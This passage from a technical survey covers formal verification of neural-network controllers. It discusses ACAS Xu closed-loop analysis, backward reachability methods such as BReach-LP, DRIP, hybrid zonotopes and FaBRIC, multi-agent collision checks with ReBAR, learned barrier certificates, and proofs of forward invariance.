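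Other studies of the 45 networks also worked forward and covered less. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) computes the states the closed loop can reach within a fixed time. *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties* (Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues) also evaluates the networks in closed loop. Sheikhi and Bak report that earlier closed-loop work by this team allowed only a few hundred feet of uncertainty in position around specific test cases.

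Sheikhi and Bak therefore proposed eight benchmarks of increasing difficulty for tools that analyse the networks without rounding. They considered the hardest, which varies the distance, heading and both speeds, "currently out of reach". Bak and Tran had already found collisions in this case, so no sound tool can prove it safe, but a tool could still search for the collisions. Random simulation rarely finds them. About 8 in a million runs ended in a collision when both aircraft were at the same altitude and the intruder flew straight. When the intruder turned steadily, the figure rose to between about 400 and 600 in a million. (These rates treat the paper's figures as percentages. The paper also labels them as collisions per million runs, but a million runs cannot contain 0.0008 collisions.)

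These collisions do not show that the original tables are unsafe, because the networks only approximate the tables. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compares five of the networks with ACAS Xu tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99% of the states where the tables report "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70% of the states where the tables require a turn. Some of these disagreements may be harmless, such as a strong left turn in place of a weak one, but the networks clearly match the tables least well in the states that matter most for safety.

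Boniol and colleagues propose compressing the tables into *binary decision diagrams*, which give the same advisory as the tables in every state of the grid. A binary decision diagram represents a table as a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the bits of the input and stores any repeated part only once. This removes the errors that the networks introduce, but determining whether aircraft that follow the tables avoid each other still requires analyzing the closed loop.

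*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) obtains guarantees for vertical advisories over unbounded time in a different way. It uses a theorem prover for the aircraft's motion and a network verifier for the networks.

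## Computing backprojection sets for neural networks

Bak and Tran avoided analysing individual neurons by rounding the network's inputs, but this changes the controller. A proof about the original network requires computing P̄(C) from its weights.

### Bounding the network forward

Tracing the commands that lead into C back through the network fails because ReLU neurons and many weight matrices have no inverse. If the last layer combines ten neurons into one command, for example, a nine-dimensional family of neuron values produces the same command. Many of those values may not arise from any state, and the traced-back set can be infinitely large.

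Rober and colleagues therefore run the network only forward. Their first method, BReach-LP, applies to linear dynamics and computes a box that contains P(C):

1. Ignore the network and use only the control limits. For each state variable, solve two linear programs to find the smallest and largest values from which some allowed input leads into C. These values define a box R̄ that contains the backreachable set.
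2. Bound the network over R̄ from below and above by functions π_L and π_U that are linear in the state.
3. Solve two more linear programs for each state variable, now requiring the command to lie between π_L and π_U. Each program gives the position of one face of the box P̄(C).

The bounds in line 2 come from CROWN, a 2018 method that α,β-CROWN builds on. CROWN starts from the network's output, written as a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons, and replaces each neuron with one of two straight lines that bound it from below and above. For a lower bound on the output, it uses the lower line for neurons with positive weights and the upper line for those with negative weights. The result is a weighted sum of the previous layer's neurons, and CROWN repeats the substitution until only the state variables are left. The lines depend on the range of each neuron's input, which CROWN finds by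 applying the same procedure to the earlier layers. CROWN also handles smooth activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh, since straight lines can bound these too.

The creeping network from the containment proof shows the steps at work. Its closed loop is x(t+1) = x + u with

u = −0.5·ReLU(x − 1) + 0.5·ReLU(−x − 1)

and the obstacle is C = [−1, 1]. Suppose the hardware can move the system by at most 2 units per step. Line 1 then gives R̄ = [−3, 3]. Over this region, ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and x/3 + 1, and ReLU(−x − 1) lies between 0 and 1 − x/3, so

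−0.5 − x/6 ≤ u ≤ 0.5 − x/6

The linear program for the upper face finds the largest x from which some u within these bounds leads into C. This is x = 1.8, where u = −0.8 moves the system to exactly 1. By symmetry, the lower face is at −1.8, so P̄(C) = [−1.8, 1.8] and the containment check fails. The network's actual command at 1.8 is −0.4, which takes the system to 1.4, outside the obstacle.

Bounds that vary with the state are better than constant ones. The network's commands over [−3, 3] range from −1 to 1. If the linear program used only this range, it would return [−2, 2].

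### Several steps back

BReach-LP goes back further by treating each computed box as the next target, so its errors build up. A refined version, ReBReach-LP, also requires every later state to lie in the box already computed for its time step and obey the command bounds there. Rober and colleagues compared the two on a double integrator whose network had two hidden layers of five neurons. They measured error as the computed box's excess area relative to the area of the smallest box around the true set. After five steps, the error was 21.96 for BReach-LP and 2.74 for ReBReach-LP. BReach-LP took 1.3 seconds to run, and ReBReach-LP took 3.4.

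HyBReach-LP, from the longer paper by Rober and colleagues, adds these constraints when it first computes each box instead of making a second pass. It is the newer algorithm in the comparison described earlier, where its error was about a fifth of BReach-LP's. It took 0.84 seconds, about the same as BReach-LP's 0.86. ReBReach-LP was the most precise, with an error of 2.97, but took 1.43 seconds. These times date from 2022 and come from a desktop computer that was already several years old, so their ratios are more informative than their absolute values.

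### Where to cut the region

All these methods let the engineer tighten the bounds by cutting R̄ into pieces and combining the results. This takes a lot of computation when there are many state variables. Each piece needs two linear programs per variable at every time step, so the uniform division into 15,625 pieces for the six-variable quadrotor needs 187,500 programs per step.

Rober and colleagues place the cuts more selectively. They simulate random states from R̄ and draw a box around those that reach C. The final box has to contain this sample box, so cutting inside it cannot make the final box smaller. The algorithm cuts the piece that extends farthest from the sample box, keeps all the samples on one side of the cut, and stops cutting a piece once a linear program shows that no state in it can lead into C. Because the samples only determine where the cuts go, missing a dangerous state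 may make the cuts less useful, but the result is still a valid over-approximation.

With uniform cuts, the quadrotor analysis took 3,796 seconds. Reusing the structure of the linear programs reduced this to 2,064 seconds, and skipping programs that could not enlarge the box reduced it to 1,365. Guided cuts, with a budget of 750 pieces, reduced the time to 28 seconds.

On the double integrator, finer cuts of R̄ eventually stopped reducing the error. *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to the boxes for intermediate steps. Cutting R̄ gives tight command bounds for the step being computed. To move one step further back, the algorithm needs a single pair of bounds that holds over the whole previous box, so it loses the tighter ones. The error also levelled off with rotated rectangles, so better-fitting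 shapes do not solve the problem.

Rober and colleagues' remedy, HyBReach-LP+, also cuts the target C and follows each piece back separately, which keeps the intermediate boxes small. When C was whole, cutting the backreachable set into 144 pieces only brought the error down to the lowest level it could reach without cutting C. The error came close to zero when they cut C into 16 pieces and allowed nine pieces of the backreachable set for each, also 144 in total. Cutting only C gave the worst results. They report that HyBReach-LP+ gives almost ten times less error for the same computing time.

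A one-step containment check has no intermediate boxes, so this floor does not affect it. The check can still fail if the cuts are in the wrong places. As shown earlier, the creeping network passes only with cuts at −1 and 1. Dividing [−3, 3] into six equal pieces works because their edges happen to include those points, but fifty equal pieces fail because the piece from 0.96 to 1.08 extends P̄(C) to 1.02.

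With several state variables, a neuron usually switches on along a slanted surface, which no grid of boxes can match exactly. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN can split on the neuron instead, analysing the states where it is on separately from those where it is off. This treats each split neuron exactly, but each split can double the number of cases.

### Refining the region

DRIP, the method of Everett and colleagues, repeatedly recomputes the bounds over the latest P̄(C) instead of cutting R̄. Like the LP methods, it applies to linear dynamics and to networks that CROWN can bound.

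For the creeping network, if the current region is [−r, r], the next one ends at

r(r + 3)/(3r + 1)

Starting from r = 3, the ends are 1.8, 1.35, about 1.163 and about 1.078. The excess over 1 shrinks by a factor of (r + 1)/(3r + 1) each round, which lies between 0.4 and 0.5 here. After 20 rounds, the excess is only about a millionth, but the check still fails, as it did from the larger domain.

A small change to the system gives a different result. Let the dynamics be x(t+1) = 1.5x + u and let the network double its commands:

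u = −ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1)

From any state outside C, the next state is now more than 1.5 units from 0, which leaves a margin of half a unit. Refinement from the same region [−3, 3] gives 1.71, then 1.05, then 0.69, and the check passes in the third round. The first-round bounds are as loose as before, but with a margin, refinement only has to make the error small, whereas for the creeping network the error must be exactly zero at the point where a neuron switches on. A check that keeps improving without passing may mean that the system has no margin. In that case further rounds will not help, and the engineer should split the neurons or retrain the controller to keep a greater distance.

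DRIP also replaces boxes with polytopes, which are regions with flat faces at any angle. A box is a poor fit for a slanted set. If the true set is a strip 10 units long and 1 unit wide at 45 degrees to the axes, the smallest box around it has six times its area. To find better faces, DRIP uses the faces of the target. Suppose one face of C requires a·x′ ≤ b, where x′ is the next state. CROWN finds a lower bound m·x + n ≤ a·x′ that is linear in the current state x. Every state that leads into C must then satisfy

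m·x + n ≤ b

which gives one face of P̄(C) without solving a linear program. For the creeping network, the face x′ ≤ 1 and the bound (5/6)x − 0.5 ≤ x′ give x ≤ 1.8 directly.

The next round also requires bounds on the network's output over a polytope. Putting a box around the polytope would lose some precision, so Everett and colleagues write each state as a weighted average of the polytope's corners and add this averaging to the front of the network as an extra linear layer. The number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of state variables, so for larger systems they offer a variant that uses boxes for this step only.

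On the double integrator, refinement with boxes stopped helping after five rounds. With polytopes, five rounds gave almost exact sets for the first three steps back, and bounding over the corners also tightened the last two. Overall, the error was 371 times lower than BReach-LP's, in about 0.3 seconds and without cuts. This comparison favours polytopes because it measures error against the true set. Rober and colleagues used the smallest box around the true set instead, which does not penalise a method for using boxes.

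Everett and colleagues then applied the containment check to the robot that passes above or below an obstacle, controlled by a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons. They divided the obstacle into four cells, a quarter of the number in the earlier work, and ran 15 rounds of refinement. The resulting set lay inside the obstacle, so they concluded that the robot never collides if it starts outside the obstacle. This conclusion holds only if the network's outputs stay within the declared velocity limits, because DRIP begins from the backreachable set.

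### Exact sets for linear systems

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, compute P(C) exactly for linear dynamics and ReLU networks. A *hybrid zonotope* is a set of the form

{c + Gξ + Hs : Aξ + Bs = b}

where every entry of ξ lies between −1 and 1 and every entry of s is either −1 or 1. (The matrices A and B here are not those of the dynamics.) Fixing the switches s leaves a single polytope, so a hybrid zonotope with m switches can represent up to 2ᵐ polytopes at once. They need not touch one another, so the set can have gaps and dents.

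Hybrid zonotopes suit ReLU networks because the graph of a ReLU neuron consists of two line segments. For ReLU(x − 1) with x between −3 and 3, one segment runs from (−3, 0) to (1, 0) and the other from (1, 0) to (3, 2). One switch selects between them. Zhang and colleagues connect the neurons layer by layer and obtain a hybrid zonotope that contains exactly the pairs of a state and the command the network outputs for it. Each neuron adds one switch, four continuous variables and three equations, whereas the size of the team's previous construction grew exponentially with the number of neurons.

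Adding equations that require the next state to lie in C gives P(C). Repeating this for each earlier step lengthens the description by the same amount. Writing down the set is quick, but most of the computation comes later, when a mixed-integer solver determines whether the set contains a starting state. This can be slow if there are many switches.

In their test on a double integrator, the network had hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons. Computing five exact sets took 0.045 seconds, and solving the mixed-integer programs took another 0.64 seconds. BReach-LP took 1.23 seconds and ReBReach-LP took 11.7 seconds, and both raised a false alarm where the exact sets proved safety. The computation for a robot with four state variables took about as long as the one for the double integrator. Both networks were tiny. The five-step set for the double integrator already had 85 switches, and a network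 with hundreds of neurons would need thousands.

If the backprojection sets are exact, the system avoids the unsafe set for T steps if and only if none of the sets for those steps contains a starting state. To check that a box-shaped C contains P(C), an engineer could instead have a solver look for a state of P(C) beyond each face of C. The creeping network passes this check in exact arithmetic because the largest state in P(C) is 1. But an exact method only removes the error of the straight-line bounds and does not give the system a margin, so a solver that tolerates constraint errors of a millionth may return 1.000002, and the check would fail again.

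### Nonlinear dynamics

When the dynamics are nonlinear, flat-faced sets can no longer describe P(C) exactly. Rober and colleagues developed BReach-MILP for these systems. It uses the tool OVERT to rewrite the dynamics in terms of linear functions and functions of one variable, such as a cosine, and to enclose each nonlinear function between two piecewise-linear ones. BReach-MILP uses this enclosure to compute R̄, computes a new enclosure over R̄ alone, and solves two mixed-integer programs for each state variable.

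BReach-MILP already needs a mixed-integer program for the curved dynamics, so it also encodes the network exactly. This restricts it to networks with piecewise-linear activation functions. Like BReach-LP, it has errors from the box shape, but its other errors come from the dynamics instead of the network. Its test case was the robot with the badly represented headings, whose network had three hidden layers of ten neurons.

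In *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu extend their approach to cover nonlinear dynamics and smooth activation functions. They enclose the dynamics in a hybrid zonotope, so the result is an over-approximation, though it can still be nonconvex. To tighten it, they compute the sets, draw boxes around them, and enclose the dynamics again over those boxes. Each round adds computation time because finding the boxes requires solving more mixed-integer programs.

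Akinwande and colleagues extend DRIP's refinement to nonlinear systems with DRiPy, part of their FaBRIC strategy. DRiPy starts from the whole operating domain and needs no control limits, which avoids the problem of a network exceeding its declared limits. In each round, it encloses the dynamics over the current region, encodes the network, and solves mixed-integer programs to find a smaller box. It stops when a round reduces the volume by less than a chosen proportion (1% in the experiments) or after a maximum number of rounds (ten in the experiments).

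They tested DRiPy on three standard problems:

- TORA is a cart with an actuator, with four state variables and a network of three hidden layers.
- Unicycle is a simplified car with four state variables and a network of one hidden layer.
- Attitude is a rotating aircraft with six state variables and a network of three hidden layers.

Each problem came with three network sizes. The largest networks had 200 neurons per layer for TORA, 1,000 for Unicycle and 128 for Attitude, far more than in the earlier studies. The comparison method, HyBReach-MILP, is the mixed-integer approach of Rober and colleagues. For five steps back with the medium-sized networks, the results were:

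| Problem | HyBReach-MILP: time, volume | DRiPy without refinement | DRiPy with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 1.1 s, 0.139 | 2.6 s, 0.157 | 5.2 s, 0.041 |
| Unicycle | 4,981 s, 1,700 | 55 s, 151 | 125 s, 42 |
| Attitude | 1,903 s, 373,000 | 91 s, 25,700 | 1,060 s, 125 |

On Attitude, the refined set is almost 3,000 times smaller than HyBReach-MILP's, which covers about 63% of the operating domain. Some of this gap comes from the 900-second limit on each solver call. When HyBReach-MILP reached this limit, as it often did, Akinwande and colleagues used the loose bound the solver had found by then. They also gave HyBReach-MILP a coarser enclosure of the dynamics on Attitude because it timed out otherwise. The result shows that DRiPy is much more precise within a practical time limit, but not how precise the older method would be with unlimited time.

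Another reason for some caution about the Unicycle results is that the paper gives an operating domain with speeds from −1 to 1, but the car starts at 1.5 and the unsafe set includes speeds up to 2. This may be a misprint. If the software used these limits, though, the backward sets leave out all faster states, and a check against them could miss a collision.

FaBRIC combines these backward sets with forward analysis, as in the 47 steps forward and 3 back described earlier. It took about three times as long as forward analysis alone to prove that TORA avoids its unsafe set, because the problem was easy and the backward steps only added work. It was 4.4 to 7.2 times faster on Unicycle and about 1.7 times faster on Attitude. However, a single forward run can also prove that the system reaches its goal, while FaBRIC needs a separate backward analysis for that. For both proofs together, FaBRIC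 was still faster on Unicycle but took up to twice as long on Attitude.

Akinwande and colleagues need under-approximations for goals. They start from an over-approximation, choose a smaller box inside it, and accept the box only if a forward run shows that every state in it reaches the goal. Their best variant found such boxes for all three problems. BURNS, Sidrane and Tumova's earlier tool, found boxes 1.2 to 1.7 times as large as theirs on TORA but none with any volume on the other two problems.

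### Fixed horizons and all-time claims

Most of these methods come with a claim of safety for a fixed number of steps:

| Method | Dynamics | Network | Computed set | Safety claimed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BReach-LP, ReBReach-LP | linear | any that CROWN can bound | box | fixed horizon |
| HyBReach-LP | linear | any that CROWN can bound | box | fixed horizon; all time if the first box lies in C |
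| HyBReach-LP+ | linear | any that CROWN can bound | union of boxes | fixed horizon |
| BReach-MILP | nonlinear | piecewise linear | box | fixed horizon |
| DRIP | linear | any that CROWN can bound | polytope | all time, for the robot in the plane |
| Hybrid zonotopes (2023) | linear | ReLU | exact | fixed horizon |
| Hybrid zonotopes, nonlinear version | nonlinear | ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and others | union of polytopes | fixed horizon |
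| FaBRIC | nonlinear | ReLU | box | fixed horizon |

Methods whose published claims cover only a fixed horizon can also be used for induction. The containment check requires only an over-approximation of the states that enter C in one step, and every method in the table can compute one. DRIP's all-time result for the robot came from comparing its one-step set with C, and an engineer could make the same comparison with a set from any of the other methods.

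Whether the comparison succeeds depends on the system as well as the method. The robot in the plane sets its velocity directly, so it has no momentum to carry it into the obstacle. The comparison is harder to satisfy for the FaBRIC problems. TORA's unsafe set has a volume of 0.026, and even DRiPy's refined five-step set is larger, at 0.041. For Attitude, the figures are 0.0004 and 125. The five-step sets are too large to fit inside C, so an all-time proof would need a larger unsafe set U that passes its own one-step check, as for the braking car. With over-approximations this loose, U could easily grow until it included the starting states.

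## Several moving agents

Most of the obstacles so far have stood still. The intruder in the ACAS Xu search moved, but only in a straight line at constant speed. The single-agent method no longer works when the obstacle is another robot whose own learned controller reacts to the first robot.

Suppose two robots share a 10-metre track and collide when their centres are within 1 metre of each other. Wherever the first robot is, it could be in a collision one second later, because the second robot could be anywhere. Dong and colleagues point out that the backprojection set of a moving obstacle, computed in fixed coordinates, covers the whole space and so excludes no starting position.

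We can solve this by describing the collision with the relative position d = x₂ − x₁. The collision set is then C = [−1, 1] at every step, wherever the robots are, which gives the induction the fixed set it needs. The robot beside the parked cars already used a relative coordinate, its clearance. If a van replaces the cars and drifts towards the robot by at most 0.5 metres a second, the robot's next clearance is still above zero, so the robot is safe whoever drives the van. This argument treats the van as a disturbance. If a known network drives the van, an analysis that includes the network can be less conservative.

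### One program per facet

ReBAR (short for relative backward reachability), the method of Dong and colleagues, includes both networks. It handles linear dynamics and ReLU networks in the plane, where p is the position of one agent relative to the other:

1. Choose a direction a.
2. Solve a mixed-integer linear program for the smallest value of a·p over all joint states in the operating domain from which the two networks bring the next relative position into C.
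3. If the smallest value is b, every relative position that can lead to a collision satisfies a·p ≥ b. This gives one facet of P̄(C).
4. Repeat for the other directions and intersect the results.

If P̄(C) lies in C, the containment lemma applies and the two agents never collide. The networks receive measured states whose errors are within a stated bound. The solver also searches over these errors, so the result holds for every error within that bound.

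The program represents the networks exactly, so loose bounds can't cause a check to fail if the chosen directions include those of C's own faces. A failure then means that, up to the solver's numerical tolerance, some joint state in the domain leads from outside C into C under some allowed measurement error. The agents may never reach that state, though.

In step 2, the solver has to search over joint states because relative position alone doesn't determine what happens next. Two robots heading for fixed goals may start from the same relative position but approach each other in one part of the room and separate in another. Bhave and Khound (2026), in *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*, say that relative coordinates *close* if, together with the input, they determine how they change. If they don't close, a proof must hold for every possible value of the missing information.

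Bhave and Khound show that a learned barrier function can prevent fewer collisions when it ignores the direction of an obstacle. Their simulated planar aircraft can brake harder when descending towards an obstacle than when climbing towards one, because it can slow a climb only by cutting thrust and letting gravity act. They trained one barrier function with the bearing to the obstacle and another without it. In 65 fast approaches from below, braking alone could have prevented a collision. The aircraft still collided in 16 of these when using the function without the bearing, compared with 5 when using the function with it.

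### From pairs to teams

ReBAR-MA extends the method to n agents by checking each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If every pair passes, no two agents that start apart ever collide, by the pairwise lemma of Dong and colleagues. The proof is by induction. If every pair is apart at step k, each pair's check shows that it is still apart at step k + 1. As with two agents, the proof assumes the joint state stays in the operating domain.

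The lemma depends on what each pair's program includes. Suppose three robots are on a line, and any two collide if they are within 1 metre of each other. Robots 1 and 3 never move, and robot 2 moves left by ReLU(2 − (x₃ − x₂)) to keep robot 3 at least 2 metres to its right. If an engineer checks robots 1 and 2 with robot 3 fixed far away on the right, neither moves and the pair passes. The other two pairs also pass. But with the robots at 0, 1.4 and 2.8 metres, robot 2 moves 0.6 metres left, to 0.8 metres, and collides with robot 1.

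A pair's program must therefore allow every position of every agent that the two controllers observe. Dong and colleagues' program does this because its variable is the joint state of the whole team. It can leave out the other agents' networks, since those agents affect the pair's next move only through their current positions.

This freedom can cause false alarms. For example, the solver may place robot 3 on top of robot 2, which triggers a large evasive move that would never happen if the robots were apart. The search can be limited to states where every pair is apart at step k, because that is the induction hypothesis. But this condition is not convex, so adding it to the program requires more integer variables.

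### What is lost without velocity

The sets in ReBAR contain relative positions but not velocities. Omitting velocities does not weaken the one-step containment check. C depends only on relative position, so if any velocity in the domain carries two separate agents into C, their relative position appears in the set and the check fails.

Recording only distance becomes a problem when momentum has made the check fail and the engineer needs a larger unsafe set. For the braking car with a top speed of 5 metres per second, the critical distance stopped growing at 12.5 metres because the search included the car's slowing down. A search that records only distance has to use the top speed at every step, so its critical distance grows from 4.5 to 9 to 13.5 metres and keeps growing until it fills the domain.

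ReBAR's multi-step sets have this weakness because each step uses the previous set of relative positions as its target. A position-only set also doesn't record whether two robots at a given relative position are moving apart or closing in, so a check against it can raise an alarm in both cases.

### The experiments

Dong and colleagues report one case that passes the containment check. One robot stands still at the origin. The other uses a network that imitates the vector field of Rober and colleagues, which steers the robot above or below an obstacle. Forward analysis gives the same false alarm as before, while ReBAR's set lies within C. However, a robot that never moves is an ordinary obstacle, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier single-agent method can handle this case.

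In the main experiment, both robots move. Their networks imitate Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles, a collision-avoidance rule under which each agent makes part of the course change needed and relies on the other to make the rest. The robots have a radius of 0.5 and move in a 10-by-10 square, by at most 1 unit per step along each axis. Trained on a million examples, the networks had a mean squared error of only 0.001, but the check failed. The dangerous region was where robot 2 was below and to the right of robot 1. Robot 2's goal is above and to the left of robot 1's, so from there their paths have to cross.

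A low average imitation error doesn't rule out large errors in a few states, and close encounters may be rare in the training data. Measurement error may also be a cause. The analysis allowed each measured coordinate to be off by 0.5, so the measured relative position could be off by 1 along each axis, which is as large as the collision distance. Dong and colleagues don't report a run without measurement error, which would help separate the two causes.

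Computing the set took 11.2 seconds on average. It contained all the dangerous relative positions found in 2 million random simulations. Dong and colleagues say it also identifies unsafe cases that the sampling missed. Some of the additional states may be unsafe, but others may be safe and included only because the set is convex.

They then gave the robots momentum, with networks that choose an acceleration of up to 2 units along each axis. For this run they report only the computation time, 9.7 seconds, which shows that the method can process a double integrator but not that the pair is safe.

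For larger teams, they used networks with two hidden layers of 20 neurons and measured the time per pair:

| Agents | Pairs | Offline time per pair | Online check per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 202 s | 1.49 ms |
| 4 | 6 | 218 s | 1.40 ms |
| 6 | 15 | 265 s | 1.59 ms |
| 8 | 28 | 251 s | 1.52 ms |
| 10 | 45 | 322 s | 1.60 ms |

The time per pair grows slowly because each program contains only two networks, however large the team. Ten agents take a little over five minutes with enough processors to run all 45 pairs at once, and would take about four hours if the pairs were run one after another. Dong and colleagues did not train these agents to avoid each other, so the experiment measures computing time and isn't an example of a safe team.

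### When containment fails

Even when the check fails, it yields a set P̄(C) of relative positions from which a collision may follow, and the agents can use this set while they are running. At each step, they solve a small linear program to determine whether any relative position consistent with the current measurements lies in P̄(C). If none does, the pair cannot collide at the next step. The linear program contains no neural network, so solving it takes only about 1.4 milliseconds.

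Dong and colleagues give two examples for the imitating pair. The program raised an alarm when robot 1 was somewhere between (4, 4.5) and (6, 5.5) and robot 2 was between (7.5, 3.5) and (9, 4.5), and simulations confirmed that some of these states lead to a collision. It ruled out a next-step collision when robot 1 was between (3, 3) and (4, 4) and robot 2 was between (0.5, 4) and (1.5, 5).

This guarantee is much weaker than the one from containment, because passing the online check now doesn't imply passing it a second later. For example, the robot with the faulty network creeps towards the parked cars and passes the check at clearances of 12 and 7 centimetres. The alarm sounds only at 2 centimetres, one second before the crash. Checking against the sets for 1, 2, …, k steps extends the guarantee to k steps, and Dong and colleagues computed five such sets. But the guarantee still ends at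 a fixed horizon, and induction can't extend it.

An alarm is useful only if it leaves the agents enough time to avoid the unsafe set. A car travelling at 5 metres per second needs five seconds to stop, so a one-second warning is too late. The horizon must be long enough for a backup action that brings the agents to a state where they can remain safe forever. Ground robots can often stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in flight, so it needs another manoeuvre with its own invariant set.

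*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) works out how far ahead a monitor must look when it checks a learned barrier function during operation. Each time it reads the state, the monitor over-approximates the states the system can reach soon and verifies the barrier conditions only there. If it reads the state every ε seconds and each check finishes within that time, it must look 2ε + h seconds ahead for its guarantee to cover the next h seconds at every moment. For the car, with a reading every half second, this is six seconds.

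Online checks also depend on communication. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) flew eight small drones outdoors. Each drone computed a box containing the states it could reach in the next four seconds and broadcast it to the others, and an overlap between boxes triggered avoidance. A full check took 500 to 520 milliseconds, of which broadcasting took about 300 to 500. ReBAR's 1.4 milliseconds doesn't include communication delay, although its networks take the joint state of all agents as input. Dong and colleagues leave to future work the case where agents observe only part of the team.

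### Learned certificates for teams

Another approach is to train a barrier function together with the controller. The function is negative in every collision by design. If it also meets a condition on its rate of change, it stays nonnegative along every trajectory that starts where it is nonnegative, so such a trajectory never reaches a collision. In *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a network trained with 8 agents controlled up to 1,024 in simulation. The evidence that it keeps them safe comes from tests, not a proof about the trained network.

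Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) prove in *GCBF+* that a single barrier function can certify the safety of a team of any size. The function takes the states of an agent and its nearest neighbours. Its value must not depend on a neighbour at the edge of the sensing range, so that it doesn't jump when a neighbour enters or leaves. The guarantee holds if the function meets the barrier condition for every agent in every team state.

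The theorem requires these conditions, and Zhang and colleagues didn't verify that their trained network meets them. They penalised violations at sampled states during training and describe formal verification of the trained network as difficult, if not impossible. In tests with more than 1,000 agents, the network trained with 8 had a safety rate above 80%. A valid certificate would rule out every collision from the starting states it covers, so the remaining failures mean that the conditions don't hold everywhere or that some starting states lay outside the certified set. Six physical drones exchanged positions in 32 trials without a collision.

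Zhang and colleagues also warn that in methods with a separate barrier for each pair of agents, an agent may have no command that satisfies the conditions for all its pairs at once. The pairwise lemma avoids this problem because the networks have already fixed every command, and the checks only determine where those commands lead.

Bhave and Khound go further towards verification, but for one vehicle among static obstacles. They prove that a barrier verified in coordinates relative to one obstacle is valid for every obstacle on a map, as long as the vehicle stays in the verified region and one command can satisfy all the conditions at once. They checked their trained functions on random samples. Rigorous bounds confirmed the barrier condition in 99.6% of sampled boxes for a double integrator and 97.2% for the planar aircraft. For a quadrotor, they tested individual states.

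In *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026) did check their certificates with a network verifier. Training and verification took about 2,200 seconds for a platoon of three vehicles following a leader, and about 7,200 seconds for six vehicles. With 30 or 300 vehicles, the computation didn't finish. Zhou and colleagues therefore reuse the three-vehicle certificates for the longer platoons, with no further verification.

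Their transfer theorem doesn't justify this step. It requires a map that matches each vehicle in the new platoon to a different vehicle in the verified one, with the same dynamics and neighbours. Thirty vehicles can't each have a different counterpart among three, so the theorem as stated covers smaller platoons but not larger ones. A proof for longer platoons would have to show that each vehicle's surroundings match some that the verifier has already covered, and that the whole platoon remains stable.

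Even the result for three vehicles has a gap. The verifier analyses a learned model of the vehicles and adds a margin for the model's error, but Zhou and colleagues measure that error only at grid points. Between those points, the error could exceed the margin.

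## Proving invariance by forward propagation

Backward methods start from C and look for the states that lead into it. One can also start from a set S of safe states, bound its *image* f(S), which contains every next state from S, and check that

f(S) ⊆ S

This is the same condition as S ⊆ P(S), the standard test for a positively invariant set. If S also lies outside C, a system that starts in S never enters C.

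For the robot beside the parked cars, let S contain the clearances from 1 to 3 metres. Straight-line bounds on the two neurons give

0.5x + 0.75 ≤ f(x) ≤ 0.375x + 1.375

so the next clearance is between 1.25 and 2.5 metres, which is inside S. The verifier runs the network forward over S, so it never has to invert the network, and it needs no backreachable set or declared control limits. The check also closes the gap that the containment proof leaves at the edge of the operating domain. It shows that the next state is in S again, so the system never leaves the region that the verifier analysed.

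The difficulty now is finding S. Many sets exclude C, but most are not invariant. Whether a set is invariant depends partly on its shape. Suppose that each step turns the state (x, y) by 45 degrees about the origin and multiplies its distance from the origin by 0.9. Every disc centred on the origin is then invariant, but no rectangle with sides parallel to the axes is. For example, the square from −1 to 1 in both coordinates is not invariant, because its corner (1, 1) moves to (0, 1.27).

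### Following the reachable sets until they return

An engineer can also compute S by propagating the starting states forward. Let F₀ be the set of starting states, and let each computed set Fₜ₊₁ contain every next state from Fₜ. Bacci and colleagues stop when a new set Fₖ lies within S, the union of the earlier sets F₀ to Fₖ₋₁. Any state in S belongs to one of these earlier sets, so its next state belongs to the following set, which also lies in S. So S is invariant, and it contains every starting state. If S doesn't intersect C, the system is safe forever. As in the backward search, this stopping rule is sound only if the tool computes each set from the previous computed set and not directly from the starting states.

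If the reachable sets are computed exactly, they may never return to states already covered, and the search may never stop. For example, if the robot starts between 5 and 6 metres from the cars, its clearance is between 3.5 and 4 metres after one step, between 2.75 and 3 after two, and between 2.375 and 2.5 after three. The intervals keep approaching 2 metres but never overlap. Rounding each interval outward to the nearest quarter of a metre makes the search stop. The third interval becomes 2.25 to 2.5, the fourth becomes 2 to 2.25, and the fifth is the same as the fourth, so there are no new states to explore.

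Over-approximation can also make the computed sets grow while the true sets shrink. If a tool encloses the turning system's states in a box after every step, each box is 1.27 times as wide as the last. After ten steps, the true set is a square about a third as wide as the starting one, and the computed box is 32 times as wide as the true set. This is called *wrapping error*. No box fits inside an earlier one, and the boxes eventually cover any obstacle. Regular octagons would work for this system, because a turn of 45 degrees maps an octagon onto itself and the step then shrinks it by a tenth.

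### Why most tools stop at a fixed horizon

Marzari and colleagues describe the same growth in Everett and colleagues' forward method, where the bounds become more conservative as the horizon gets longer. Most tools therefore require the user to specify a horizon, and they return one set for each time step in it.

Some fixed-horizon tools also solve problems where the stopping rule does not apply. The discrete-time algorithm in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) bounds a learned model one step at a time under a planned sequence of inputs. If the inputs differ from step to step, finding a set that lies inside an earlier one does not prove invariance, because the next input may send the same states somewhere else.

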